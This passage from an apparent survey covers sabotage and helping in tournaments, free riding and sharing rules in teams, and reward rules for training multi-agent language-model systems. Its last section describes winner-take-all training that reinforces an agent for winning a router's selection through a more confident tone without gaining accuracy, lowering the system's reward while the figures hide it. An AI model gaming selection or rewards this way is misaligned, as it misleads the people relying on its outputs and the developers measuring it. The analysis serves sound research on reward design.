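If the designer widens the prize spread to encourage effort, the reward for sabotage rises by the same amount. A more accurate judge also raises both rewards equally, because accuracy increases g(0). Any difference between how much effort and how much sabotage the agents choose therefore comes only from the costs of the two activities.

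The equation also applies to help, since help is sabotage with the sign reversed. At a spread of 4, an agent that gives its rival a tip worth one unit of output loses about one unit of expected prize, so it will keep the tip to itself even if sharing it takes no time.

Suppose sabotage costs s² in the example, so its marginal cost is 2s. Each agent then destroys output equal to one eighth of the prize spread. The table shows averages per agent.

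| Tournament | Effort | Output destroyed | Output left | Cost of effort and sabotage | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 4, no sabotage possible | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spread 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Spread 8/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Spread 4/3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

At a spread of 4, the agents work as hard as before, but sabotage destroys half of their output and itself takes effort. They would produce more surplus by doing nothing. With a spread of D, the surplus per agent is D/8 − 3D²/64, which is highest at D = 4/3.

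Lazear argued that when pay depends on comparing workers, a smaller pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour, so some pay compression is efficient. Personnel managers often defended compressed pay scales by saying that they preserved harmony among workers. Lazear thought this far from obvious, since better workers may resent earning little more than the rest.

In the example, the smaller spread reduces output per agent from 0.5 to 0.17. It is still an improvement because costs fall by more, from 0.75 to 0.08. A designer who counted only repaired faults would see no reason to cut the spread.

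How far to cut the spread depends on how much harder sabotage is than work. If sabotage cost 5s² instead of s², the best spread would be about 3.3 and the surplus would be 0.37, not far below the 0.5 possible without sabotage. If sabotage cost s²/2, the same as effort, the agents would on average destroy everything they produced, and the best spread would be zero. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that Drago and Turnbull made a similar proposal in 1991, that organizations where sabotage is a serious threat should motivate people by some means other than a tournament.

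The table also assumes that time spent on sabotage doesn't make work harder. Amegashie analyzes the case where the cost depends on the sum of effort and sabotage, as it would if both took time from the same working day. The conditions for effort and sabotage are then identical, so the model determines only their total, which equals what effort would have been without sabotage. If that total is 1 and an agent spends 0.3 of it on sabotage, the agent produces only 0.7, and a rival who does the same amount of sabotage destroys 0.3 of that.

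A smaller spread does not reduce sabotage in every model. In a 2003 model by Kong-Pin Chen, effort rises with the prize but sabotage does not, so cutting the spread would only reduce effort. Both surveys trace this to restrictive assumptions. In Amegashie's 2012 two-stage model, there is no sabotage while the prize is below a threshold, and effort rises with the prize. Above the threshold, effort stops rising and sabotage rises instead. A designer who knew the threshold could set the prize there and get the most effort the contest can produce, with no sabotage.

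### Who gets sabotaged

When a tournament has three or more agents, a saboteur has to choose which rival to target, and the usual prediction is that it picks the most able one.

Suppose C would beat A 20% of the time and B 60% of the time, and has to beat both to win. If these chances are independent, C wins 12% of the time. C can also damage one rival's work enough to raise its chance of beating that rival by ten percentage points. Damaging A's work raises C's chance of winning to 30% of 60%, or 18%. Damaging B's work raises it only to 20% of 70%, or 14%, because C would still usually lose to A.

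Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, modeled contestants who know one another's abilities. He proved that in any equilibrium, a contestant with a higher expected output suffers at least as much sabotage from every other contestant as one with a lower expected output. The sabotage narrows the gap between the two without reversing it.

Sabotage can also completely close the gap between agents' chances of winning. Suppose each unit of sabotage destroys one unit of output, and the effort required depends only on an agent's total sabotage. If every agent sabotages all its rivals, they must then all have the same chance of winning. If two agents had different chances, a third could shift some of its sabotage from the weaker to the stronger, which would improve its own chances without extra effort.

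One of Münster's examples, with numbers added here, shows how this works. A and B are equally able, and C's costs are twice theirs. For a suitable prize, A and B each put in 1 unit of effort and destroy 0.5 units of their rivals' output, while C puts in 0.5 and destroys 0.25. Most of this damage hits A and B, who lose about 0.58 units each, while C loses about 0.08. Each is left with an average output of about 0.42, so each wins one time in three.

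If luck plays a large enough part, two strong agents and one weak one can end up equal like this as long as the weak agent's costs are no more than 2.5 times theirs. Above that limit, nobody sabotages the weak agent, and the strong ones keep some advantage. The limit is lower with more contestants, at about 1.6 for two strong agents among ten.

When contestants have equal chances of winning, a tournament fails at one of its purposes, which is to find out who is best. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) describes the same problem in winner-take-all tournaments. A tournament can also select for the wrong ability, since the best saboteur may not be very good at the work. Amegashie reports Lazear's related point that if people rise by beating their colleagues, aggressive workers (hawks) end up at the top rather than peaceable ones (doves),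 so a firm may do better to pay its senior managers for individual output.

Chen's 2003 model gives a weaker version of the prediction. In that model, each further act of sabotage against the same victim does less damage, whoever commits it, so the contestant with the highest expected output is not always the main target. Who is targeted most depends on how good each contestant is at work compared with sabotage.

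In other settings, contestants may aim elsewhere:

- Some agents are easy to damage. Münster gives the example of new workers who depend on colleagues for information. In his model, such easy victims win less often, and of two contestants who behave alike, the more vulnerable one suffers more sabotage.
- If there is a prize for everyone except the last, contestants want to avoid coming last, so they sabotage the weakest.
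- In a contest between teams, the best target can be the other side's weakest member. Amegashie explains that this happens when each member's contribution has diminishing returns and also makes teammates more productive. The least able member's work then matters most at the margin.
- In a knockout with semi-finals, the ablest player may interfere in the other semi-final by helping the weaker player, so as to meet an easier opponent in the final.

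### Staying out and holding back

In the three-agent example, A, B and C are equally likely to win, but A and B each spend 0.625 on effort and sabotage, while C spends 0.31. If the prize is 3, each agent wins 1 on average, which leaves A and B with 0.375 each and C with 0.69. A and B would therefore prefer an outside job that paid 0.5, while C would prefer the tournament. A designer who hoped to select the ablest agent could then be left with only C, the least able.

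Ability is a disadvantage here because abler agents choose to work harder, and the extra effort costs them more than they save by being efficient. Münster shows that this holds when the cost of effort grows as a power of effort, as in the example. If the cost grows exponentially, the two effects cancel, and if it grows faster still, the ablest are better off. The designer can always keep the ablest by paying everyone to take part, but a payment high enough for them is more than weaker contestants need.

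Agents who do enter may avoid looking strong. Gürtler and Münster (2010) studied this in tournaments with more than one round. If A leads after the first round, the others aim their sabotage at A in the second, which erases some of A's lead. A expects this, so first-round effort is worth less to it. By the same logic, posting the standings between rounds would reduce first-round effort.

In a 2013 paper, the same two economists assumed that contestants dislike being sabotaged, even apart from its effect on the result. Contestants may then help their rivals in early rounds, or even sabotage their own work, to avoid becoming a target later. The assumption fits people better than software. Chowdhury and Gürtler add that these results hold only if nobody has an unbeatable lead before the final round. Sabotage is pointless against such a lead, so an agent that can build one early has no reason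 to hold back.

### More rivals, less sabotage

Kai Konrad argued in 2000 that sabotage is mainly a problem in small contests. An agent that improves its own work keeps all the benefit, but one that sabotages a rival shares the benefit with the other contestants.

With n equally able agents, we can work out the size of this effect because their chances of winning always add up to 1. Suppose one more unit of output raises an agent's chance by 12 percentage points. If a saboteur destroys a unit of B's output, B's chance falls by about 12 points, and the other n − 1 agents split those points equally. The saboteur gets all 12 if there are two agents, but only 4 if there are four, because the two bystanders also get 4 each. Münster's equations confirm that destroying a unit of a rival's output raises an agent's chance of winning by 1/(n − 1) as much as producing one more unit itself.

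In the earlier example, suppose the designer always sets the spread so that each agent puts in 1 unit of effort, and that an agent's cost of sabotage is the square of the total amount they do. Each agent then destroys 0.5 units when there are two agents, 0.17 when there are four and 0.06 when there are ten. The surplus per agent rises from −0.25 with two agents to 0.31 with four and 0.44 with ten. If even the first bit of sabotage had a substantial cost, agents would stop sabotaging altogether once they had enough rivals.

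The argument fails if one act can harm every rival at once. Suppose B corrupts a test server that the other three agents rely on and B does not. Lowering all their outputs by one unit helps B as much as raising its own by one, however many rivals there are. *Sabotage in Contests* gives this as the reason the number of contestants did not matter in an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, where sabotage reduced the output of all opponents. The tournament model in *How Many Winners Are Good to Have?* (2005) likewise predicts that neither effort nor sabotage depends on the number of agents.

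The figures above also depend on the assumption that sabotaging one rival makes it harder to sabotage another. If sabotaging each rival instead took a separate effort of s², each of four agents would destroy only a sixth of a unit of any one rival's output, but across three rivals this again adds up to 0.5. Each of ten agents would also destroy 0.5 in total, because the first bit of damage to each additional rival takes little effort.

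Contestants with no realistic chance of winning don't much reduce the gain from sabotaging a rival. If ten agents enter but only A and B have a realistic chance, A gets nearly all the benefit of harming B, as it would in a contest of two.

Agents may also not know how many rivals they have. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, shows that concealing this number can lead to higher overall performance than revealing it.

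### When the effort is itself wasteful

So far, we have assumed that the designer wants the agents' effort. But some effort is wasteful, as when agents compete by writing letters to the customer about their own merits, or when an employee keeps pressing the boss for a promotion. If sabotage discourages this kind of effort, it reduces that waste.

Sabotage does not always discourage effort, though. In the two-agent example with a spread of 4, each agent would spend 0.5 on letters whether or not sabotage was possible, and another 0.25 on sabotage if it was. If each agent had to divide the same working day between letters and sabotage, as in Amegashie's calculation, total spending would be the same with or without sabotage.

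Sabotage reduces total waste only if it, or the fear of it, makes somebody compete less. In the two-agent Tullock contest for a prize of 100, total spending fell from 50 to 32 when one agent's effort cost four times as much as the other's. If agent 1 can use sabotage to put agent 2 at that disadvantage, agent 1's average gain rises from 25 to 64, so the sabotage is worth up to 39 to agent 1. Total waste is then 42 if the sabotage costs 10, which is less than the original 50, but 62 if it costs 30. If both agents sabotage each other, they are equal again and spend 25 each, plus the full cost of the sabotage.

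A threat of attack wastes less if nobody has to carry it out. For instance, a lobbyist may keep quiet because conspicuous lobbying attracts attacks, and then neither side spends anything. The tendency to hold back in early rounds deprives a tournament's designer of useful work, but in lobbying it would be an advantage because it reduces wasteful spending.

The number of contestants has mixed effects too. In Tullock's model, total spending always rises with the number of contestants. Konrad showed that this need not be true when contestants can sabotage each other, because sabotage shrinks as the field grows. Shinohara studied rent seeking between teams whose members can sabotage their own teammates, and found that the dissipation rate always rises with the number of teams but can rise or fall as teams add members.

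## Theory of teams: when sharing a joint outcome leads to idleness or conflict

A designer who wants agents to stop harming one another can pay them a share of their joint result instead of comparing them, but the harder problem is then getting them to work.

### Free riding under equal shares

Suppose four agents work on the same program. As in the tournament example, effort e adds e to the output and costs the agent e²/2, so the efficient effort is 1. The team then produces 4 at a cost of 0.5 per agent, which leaves a surplus of 2.

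If the agents split the output equally, each gets back only a quarter of whatever it adds. Each therefore works only until the marginal cost of effort reaches 1/4, which happens at e = 1/4. The whole team produces 1, and the surplus falls to 0.875. Hiring more agents doesn't raise output, because ten agents would each choose 1/10 and again produce 1 in total.

Unequal shares don't help either. An agent with share s chooses effort s, and the shares add up to 1, so the team still produces 1. If one agent got everything, it would work efficiently and the others would do nothing, for a surplus of only 0.5. Equal shares are the best division here because the agents are identical. *Equal Output Sharing in Teams with Heterogeneous Agents* finds that when members differ in productivity and effort costs, equal shares remain best for some technologies but typically not otherwise. *Incentive Design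 with Spillovers* (2024) offers a rule of thumb for who should get more, based on each agent's productivity multiplied by its centrality, which is roughly how strongly its work affects the others' work. If all agents value money in the same way, and each extra unit is worth less to them than the last, agents for whom this product is higher should get more in every outcome.

A piece rate would solve the problem, but only if the designer could see who produced what. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz posed the problem of unobserved contributions in 1972 and proposed having someone monitor the team.

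### Holmström's theorem

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) studied what a designer can do without monitoring. The paper's best-known result is that no way of dividing up the joint output makes efficient effort an equilibrium.

Border (2004) gives an exact version in lecture notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*. With two or more agents, no budget-balanced sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. A sharing rule sets each agent's payment at every level of output and may include fines. It is budget-balanced if the payments always add up to exactly the output. The result assumes that the designer sees only the joint output, which rises smoothly with each agent's effort and without increasing returns. Each agent's cost also rises smoothly with effort, and its marginal cost never falls.

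The four-agent example shows why. If A slacks slightly and output falls from 4 to 3.99, A saves almost 0.01 in effort. To deter this, the rule must cut A's pay by at least that much whenever output is 3.99. But B, C or D could have caused the same fall, and the designer can't tell who did, so the rule must cut everybody's pay by almost 0.01. These cuts would total almost 0.04, but under budget balance total pay falls only as much as output, by 0.01. At least one agent therefore loses no more than 0.0025 in pay and gains by slacking.

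A bonus for reaching exactly 4 has the same problem. If the team misses the target and A loses its bonus, budget balance requires that the money go to a teammate, who then has a reason to make the team miss.

The theorem depends on output rising smoothly with each agent's effort. Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer (2009), in *Efficient tournaments within teams*, cite a 1993 paper by Legros and Matthews that found exceptions, such as when the smallest contribution determines the output. Suppose the program works only as well as its weakest part, so output is four times the lowest effort. If A slacks by 0.01, output falls by 0.04 and A's quarter share falls by 0.01. Equal shares then make an effort of 1 an equilibrium. (So is any lower effort that all four agents share, because nobody gains by making one part better than the rest.)

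### Letting an outsider absorb the difference

Budget balance is the other assumption a designer can drop. In Border's example, each agent gets a fixed payment, say 0.9, if output reaches 4 and nothing if it falls short. An agent that slacks loses 0.9 and saves at most 0.5, so it does better by working. An outsider, such as the firm's owner, keeps the remaining 0.4, or the entire output if the team misses the target. Holmström saw this as a new role for the owner, and as a reason why firms whose owners and workers are partly different people have an advantage over partnerships.

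The arrangement has three weaknesses. If the other three agents do nothing, the fourth would have to spend 8 to reach the target alone, so everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium. The outsider keeps 3.99 if the team narrowly fails but only 0.4 if it succeeds, so it could profit by paying one agent to slack. If there is no outsider, the members have to destroy the output themselves after a failure, although they would all rather share it.

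A gentler rule appears in *Holmstrom (1999)*, a set of online notes. In the example, it pays each agent the whole joint output minus 3 whenever output is below 4. An agent then bears the full loss from its own slacking, and idleness is no longer an equilibrium. But if output falls below 3, every agent owes money, which some may be unable to pay. (A training score, by contrast, need not balance, so a developer can credit every agent with the full joint result.)

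*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that repetition can also replace the outsider. Suppose the four agents share output equally, and each works at effort level 1 until they can tell from output that somebody has slacked, after which they all drop to 1/4 permanently. An agent that slacks gains 0.28 in that round and loses 0.28 in every later one, so it has no reason to slack if there is always at least an even chance of another round.

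### Dividing the outcome by contribution

A designer who can measure contributions can give each agent a share of the output equal to that agent's share of the total contribution. Corchón treats such cooperative production as a contest in which the joint output is the prize.

When the joint output is the sum of the contributions, an agent that contributes e gets e, as under a piece rate, and effort is efficient. With diminishing returns, agents work too hard. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* credits this point to Amartya Sen, who made it about producer cooperatives in 1966.

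Suppose the joint output is four times the square root of total effort. The efficient effort for each agent is still 1, but joint output is now 8, and each agent's surplus is 1.5.

| Division of the output | Effort per agent | Joint output | Surplus per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.40 | 5.0 | 1.18 |
| Half equally, half by contribution | 1 | 8.0 | 1.50 |
| By contribution | 1.45 | 9.6 | 1.36 |

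The mixture works because equal sharing leads to too little effort and sharing by contribution leads to too much. The right weight on contribution equals the percentage by which output rises when total effort rises by 1%. Here output rises by 0.5%, so the weight is one half.

This solution requires identical agents. Corchón and Beviá, in *Cooperative Production and Efficiency*, allow agents to differ and examine a large class of sharing rules. A rule in this class leads to efficient effort only if output is proportional to total input, in which case the agents gain nothing by producing together.

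### When harming a teammate pays

Now suppose the four agents have each contributed 25 to a pot of 100, and they divide it in proportion to measured contribution. If C destroys 10 of B's contribution, the measured total falls to 90 and C's share rises from 25% to 27.8%. C's payout also depends on how far the pot falls.

| Fall in the pot | C receives | B receives | A and D each receive |
|---|---|---|---|
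| 4 | 26.7 | 16.0 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| 15 | 23.6 | 14.2 | 23.6 |

A small act of sabotage benefits the saboteur if its share rises by a larger percentage than the joint outcome falls. For a larger act, we have to multiply the new share by the new joint outcome and compare the result with what the saboteur received before. When pay is proportional to contribution, the saboteur gains if the joint outcome falls by a smaller percentage than the total measured contribution, which here means by less than 10 percent. C must also subtract any loss it incurs in carrying out the sabotage. The bystanders gain as much as C does without doing anything, so each agent may be tempted to leave the sabotage to another.

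The pot may fall by less than 10 because of diminishing returns, for instance if other agents would have found many of the same faults as B. If C only damages the record, say by removing B's name from the program's change history, the pot may not fall at all, and C then receives 27.8. If the others build on B's work, the pot can fall by more than 10, and C loses.

Beviá and Corchón (2006), in *Rational sabotage in cooperative production*, find that sabotage depends on congestion, the technology of sabotage, the number of agents, the sharing rule and the degree of meritocracy, meaning how closely pay follows contribution. Other things being equal, meritocratic systems give agents more incentive to sabotage than egalitarian ones. If the pot falls by 4, C would get only 24 under equal sharing. If the agents divide part of the pot by contribution and the rest equally, C gains only when the first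 part exceeds 37.5% of the pot.

An agent's incentive to sabotage also depends on its relative productivity, according to *Rational Sabotage in Cooperative Production with Heterogeneous Agents* (2006), which lets the agents in the model differ. Suppose the agents divide half the pot by contribution and the other half equally, and A has contributed 50 of the 100 units and D only 10. If either of them destroys 10 units of B's contribution and the pot falls from 100 to 96, A's pay rises from 37.5 to 38.7, but D's falls from 17.5 to 17.3. A, the strongest member, gains because more of its pay comes from the half divided by contribution, while D, the weakest, relies more on the half divided equally. In the tournaments discussed earlier, the strongest agent was usually the victim of sabotage.

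Overwork and sabotage have the same cause in these examples. Total pay always equals the joint output, so if an agent earns more from its last unit of work than that unit adds, the difference comes out of its teammates' pay. The agent then works too much, and its teammates would gain by destroying that unit. If the agent earns less than the unit adds, its teammates receive the rest, so it works too little and they would gain by helping it. Among identical agents, effort is efficient exactly when one agent's last unit of work leaves the others' pay unchanged. The others then have no reason to destroy a little of that agent's work, as long as the damage lowers the measure and the output in the same way as doing less work would.

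The survey *Meritocracy, Efficiency, Incentives and Voting in Cooperative Production* lists three limits on how meritocratic a cooperative should be: overwork, sabotage and voting. Voting is a limit because members may choose an inefficient scheme that suits them.

### Teams that compete with other teams

Free riding can be useful when the joint outcome is a prize that teams compete for. *Collective Rent Dissipation* (Nitzan, 1991) studies groups that compete for a fixed prize and whose members each choose their own effort. The winning group divides a fraction δ of the prize in proportion to effort and the rest equally. If the group has N members and total effort A, a member who contributed effort a gets the fraction δa/A + (1 − δ)/N of the prize.

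Suppose two teams of two compete for a prize of 100, and each team's chance of winning follows Tullock's formula with r = 1. If both teams share the prize equally, each member free rides on its partner, and all four agents together spend 25. If both teams divide the prize in proportion to effort, the agents spend 75, the same as four individuals competing for themselves. Spending less is better if the spending is pure waste, as in lobbying.

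But a team that shares equally is vulnerable to one that doesn't. These are the equilibria when both teams know each other's rules:

| Sharing rules | Team 1 spends | Team 2 spends | Team 1's net gain | Team 2's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equal | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Team 1 by effort, Team 2 equal | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Both by effort | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Dividing by effort is the better of these two rules for each team, whatever the other does, so both teams adopt it and both end up worse off. Lee (1995), in *Endogenous Sharing Rules in Collective-Group Rent-Seeking*, found the same for two groups of equal size that choose their own rules. Total spending returned to Tullock's level.

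*Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* questions whether a team can know its rival's prize-sharing rule, since the rival's members could secretly change it after announcing it. In its model, the rules are hidden and the prize may include benefits that all members enjoy at once, such as reputation. The group more likely to win chooses the more egalitarian rule. Larger groups also win more often unless the prize is purely private, although free riding might seem to put them at a disadvantage. Flamand and Troumpounis (2015), in *Prize-sharing rules in collective rent-seeking*, review the wider literature on how sharing rules affect waste and the disadvantage of larger groups.

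Dividing a team's prize in proportion to effort also gives teammates a reason to sabotage each other. With r = 1, a member's expected reward is the prize times its own effort divided by the total effort of everyone in the contest. More effort by its partner lowers this reward exactly as much as more effort by an opponent, so the member has the same incentive to sabotage either. With equal sharing, the partner's effort raises the member's reward.

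### Paying agents to help

Equal shares are a weak incentive to work, but they reward work and help equally. In the four-agent example, an agent gets a quarter of each unit it adds to the joint output, whether through its own work or a teammate's. Under a piece rate, it gets nothing for helping, and in a tournament, helping reduces its chance of winning. In *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, Drago and Garvey (1998) model how help depends on the pay package and on how the firm allocates tasks. They predict that strong promotion incentives increase individual effort and reduce help, and they test this on Australian workers.

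*Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (Itoh, 1991) shows that the designer wants either a strict division of labour or substantial teamwork, and never just a little help. One likely reason is that an agent only helps if its pay depends on a teammate's results, which exposes it to the teammate's luck. If helping also takes effort away from the agent's own task, even a little help requires significant exposure to this risk, and the designer has to pay the agent for bearing it.

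In *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (1991), Itoh assumes that the first bit of help is almost no burden to the helper and takes no effort away from its own task. When agent A helps agent B, diminishing returns lead B to work less on its own task, but the designer can also pay B less for this lower effort. Itoh proves that the saving outweighs the free riding when luck affects the two tasks independently, so the designer should make both agents responsible for both tasks.

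When luck affects the agents alike, there is more reason to compare them instead of rewarding them jointly, because comparison cancels out the shared luck. Itoh also allows for sabotage and finds that if one task is much harder to reward than the other, comparison is better once the correlation in luck passes a threshold, even though it makes agents harm each other. If the difference is small enough, joint responsibility is better at any correlation. The designer may be able to prevent sabotage by keeping the agents apart, for example by sending two candidates for promotion to offices in California and Massachusetts. Comparison is then worthwhile at a lower correlation.

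Itoh also considers agents who make agreements among themselves. These agreements never benefit the designer if the agents see only what the designer sees. But if the agents can observe each other's effort, they can hold each other to an agreed level of work, and the designer may gain by paying them jointly and letting them make their own agreement.

### Ranking partners without a budget breaker

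Gershkov and colleagues show that ranking partners by effort can also eliminate free riding. In their model, partners divide exactly what they produce and learn, with some error, who worked hardest. Holmström's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that joint output is the only information available.

Two partners produce the sum of their efforts, and each pays e²/2 for its own effort. The one ranked first gets a share s of the joint output and the other gets 1 − s. Tullock's formula gives the chances of coming first, with r measuring how accurate the ranking is. Each partner then chooses effort (1 − r + 2rs)/2. With s = 1/2 the partners split the output equally and choose 1/2, the usual free riding. A larger s adds a reason to work, and effort reaches the efficient level of 1 when

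s = (1 + r)/(2r)

At r = 1, the winner has to get everything. At r = 2, the winner gets 75%, and a winner-take-all split would make both partners work too hard, with an effort of 1.5. At r = 5, 60% is enough, so an accurate ranking allows nearly equal shares. If r is below 1, the winner would have to get more than the whole output and the loser would have to pay the difference, which is impossible if a partner's share can't be negative. If r is above 5, the efficient equilibrium disappears, because a partner does better by slacking and accepting the loser's share.

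The result extends to larger teams. By the paper's formula, our four agents would reach the efficient effort at r = 2 if the winner got 62.5% of the output and the others got 12.5% each.

Gershkov and colleagues do not consider sabotage. Each partner in their model chooses only its own effort. Suppose that, in the two-partner example with r = 2, one partner destroys a tenth of the other's work before the judge ranks them. The saboteur's chance of coming first rises from 50% to 55%, but the joint output falls from 2 to 1.9, so its average pay stays at almost exactly 1. Even a small cost would make the sabotage unprofitable. If the saboteur instead only makes the other's work look a tenth smaller, the output stays at 2 and the saboteur's average pay rises to 1.05. Partners under this scheme therefore have little reason to destroy each other's work, but they do have a reason to take credit for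 it.

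## Theory of credit assignment: what each reward rule teaches a learning agent

Unlike the partners' payments in the last section, training scores don't have to add up to what the agents produce, so a developer has more ways to assign credit. But training reinforces any behaviour that raises a score, even if the developer didn't intend it.

### How a score changes an agent

In an example system of two agents, agent 1 collects notes on a question, and agent 2 reads them and writes the answer. For now, agent 1 writes careful notes half the time and hasty notes the other half. The answer scores 0.9 after careful notes and 0.8 after hasty ones.

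After each attempt, the training algorithm makes agent 1 more likely to write the same kind of notes again, in proportion to the score. Careful notes get a push of 0.9 and hasty notes a push of 0.8. The two kinds occur equally often, so the average net push towards careful notes is ½ × 0.9 − ½ × 0.8 = 0.05. This small push adds up over many attempts.

Methods of this kind are called policy gradient methods. Agent i's update is Ψᵢ × Xᵢ, where Xᵢ is its training signal (the score) and Ψᵢ is the change in its settings that would make its latest output more likely. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026), a paper on teams of large language models (LLMs), calls a signal gradient-correct if the average update points in the direction that raises the joint reward fastest.

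### Four rules

Write G for the joint reward, N for the whole team and v(S) for what a group S of its agents would achieve without the rest. Suppose agent 2 scores 0.7 without any notes, and notes without an answer are worth nothing. When agent 1 writes careful notes, the four rules give these scores:

| Rule | Agent i's training signal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | G | 0.9 | 0.9 |
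| Winner-take-all | G if the system outputs i's text, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Difference reward | v(N) − v(N without i) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value | average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all orders of joining | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The difference reward goes back to *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), by the NASA researchers Wolpert and Tumer. They wanted to steer large collectives of learning programs that nobody could model in detail. Their main requirement was that any change that raises an agent's own payoff must also raise the joint reward, G. A payoff meets this requirement if it equals G minus something the agent's action can't affect, because the agent can then gain only by raising G. They named one version the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him.

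A difference reward also penalizes an agent for harm to others. In one of Wolpert and Tumer's test problems, players choose which night to visit a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. Suppose a visitor on a crowded night gains 3 units of enjoyment but reduces the other guests' enjoyment by 5 units in total. The visitor's difference reward is −2, so training would make such visits rarer. A reward based only on the visitor's own enjoyment would be 3, and training would make them more common.

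The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, imagines that the agents join the team one at a time in random order. Each agent's share is the average amount that its arrival adds. For a team of n agents, the formula that Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, give is

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

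where the sum runs over every group T that leaves out agent i, and |T| is the size of the group. In the example, agent 1 adds nothing if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, for an average of 0.1. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, three axioms single out this rule. The shares add up to exactly what the contributing agents achieve, they don't depend on how the agents are labelled, and when two games are combined, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in both.

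### What winner-take-all reinforces

Ben-Gal and Tong analyze winner-take-all in a routed system. Several agents answer the same prompt without seeing one another's answers, a program called a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. The router gives each answer a rating s and picks agent j's answer with probability

pⱼ = (1 − ε) × exp(sⱼ/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)] + ε/K

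Here K is the number of agents, and ε is the fraction of picks that the router makes completely at random. The best-rated answer wins more reliably when the temperature τ is lower. At ε = 0, this is Tullock's formula, with exp(s) in place of spending and 1/τ in place of decisiveness. The agents are therefore in a contest for selection, but the winner gets whatever its own answer earns instead of a fixed prize.

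In Ben-Gal and Tong's example, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Agent 1's contribution is how much the expected reward would fall if agent 1 were absent and the router had to use agent 2's answer. The displaced return is what agent 2 would have earned in the 80% of cases that go to agent 1.

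| Correct answers | Shared reward (average) | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Displaced return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2's | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Under winner-take-all, agent 1's reward always equals the sum of the last two columns. When both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing but still receives 0.8. When only agent 2's answer is correct, agent 1 does harm but receives no penalty.

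Ben-Gal and Tong's Theorem 1 extends this to learning. Let Uⱼ be agent j's average reward under winner-take-all. Exactly one agent collects the reward each time, so the system's average reward is U₁ + … + U_K. Winner-take-all training moves agent i in the direction that raises Uᵢ fastest, while the correct direction raises the whole sum fastest. The two differ by agent i's effect on the other agents' average rewards, so the bias of winner-take-all equals the return that agent i takes from its competitors.

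For example, suppose agent 1 answers correctly 60% of the time and agent 2 does so 90% of the time, and the router picks each half the time. The system's average reward is 0.75, with 0.30 from agent 1 and 0.45 from agent 2. Now suppose agent 1 adopts a more confident tone, which doesn't change its accuracy but gets it picked 80% of the time. Its reward rises to 0.48 and agent 2's falls to 0.18, so the system's average drops to 0.66. Winner-take-all still reinforces the confident tone because it raises agent 1's own reward.

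The bias disappears if the router ignores the answers, for example by picking at random, because agent 1 then can't affect how often its competitors win. (Such a router is of little use for finding the best answer.) The bias also disappears if agent 1's output carries no information about the displaced return, as when its competitors are always wrong and there is no return to take from them. In general, the bias is zero exactly when the displaced return is uncorrelated with every direction in which training could move the agent.

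Ben-Gal and Tong describe winner-take-all rewards as training agents to get selected rather than to help the system succeed. They warn that this pressure can favour risky outputs over good, safe ones without the reward figures showing it.

### Shared reward is right on average but noisy

Shared reward has no such bias. Agent i's settings affect the system only through its output, so the kind of output that leads to a higher joint reward on average gets the larger average push, as the careful notes did. The drawback is that the joint reward also reflects the other agents' luck.

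Suppose each of ten agents independently fixes either no faults or two, with equal probability, and they all receive the total as their score. Each agent contributes a variance of 1, so the total has a variance of 10, and nine tenths of the variance in any agent's score comes from the other agents. With a hundred agents, that fraction is 99%. An agent that fixes nothing when the others fix many is strongly reinforced for fixing nothing. Such errors cancel out over many attempts, but the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team.

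Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options, which give employees a reason to care about the whole company. Stock options usually work better in small firms, because an employee of a large firm can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also presents credit for each agent's own effect as a way to discourage free riding. In an example of shared reward from *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), a team member who made only wrong claims gets the same reward as the two who made a correct finding. But each agent's score still rises by the full amount it adds, so on average training favours useful work. An agent that learns to idle does so because of noise in its reward, which shrinks with more data. The four partners in the last section had a reason to slack that more data would not remove,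 because each got back only a quarter of what it added.

Shared reward remains popular despite the noise. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, tagged 84 works on LLM-based multi-agent systems and related topics. The most common reward types were hybrids (15 works) and shared reward (10).

A developer cannot tell from the reward record alone which agent contributed. Ben-Gal and Tong prove this with two systems, each with two agents that are each right half the time. One system always uses agent 1's answer and the other always uses agent 2's, so agent 1 decides everything in the first system and nothing in the second. Yet both systems succeed half the time. To tell them apart, the developer needs records that match each reward to what the agents did.

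### Subtracting a baseline

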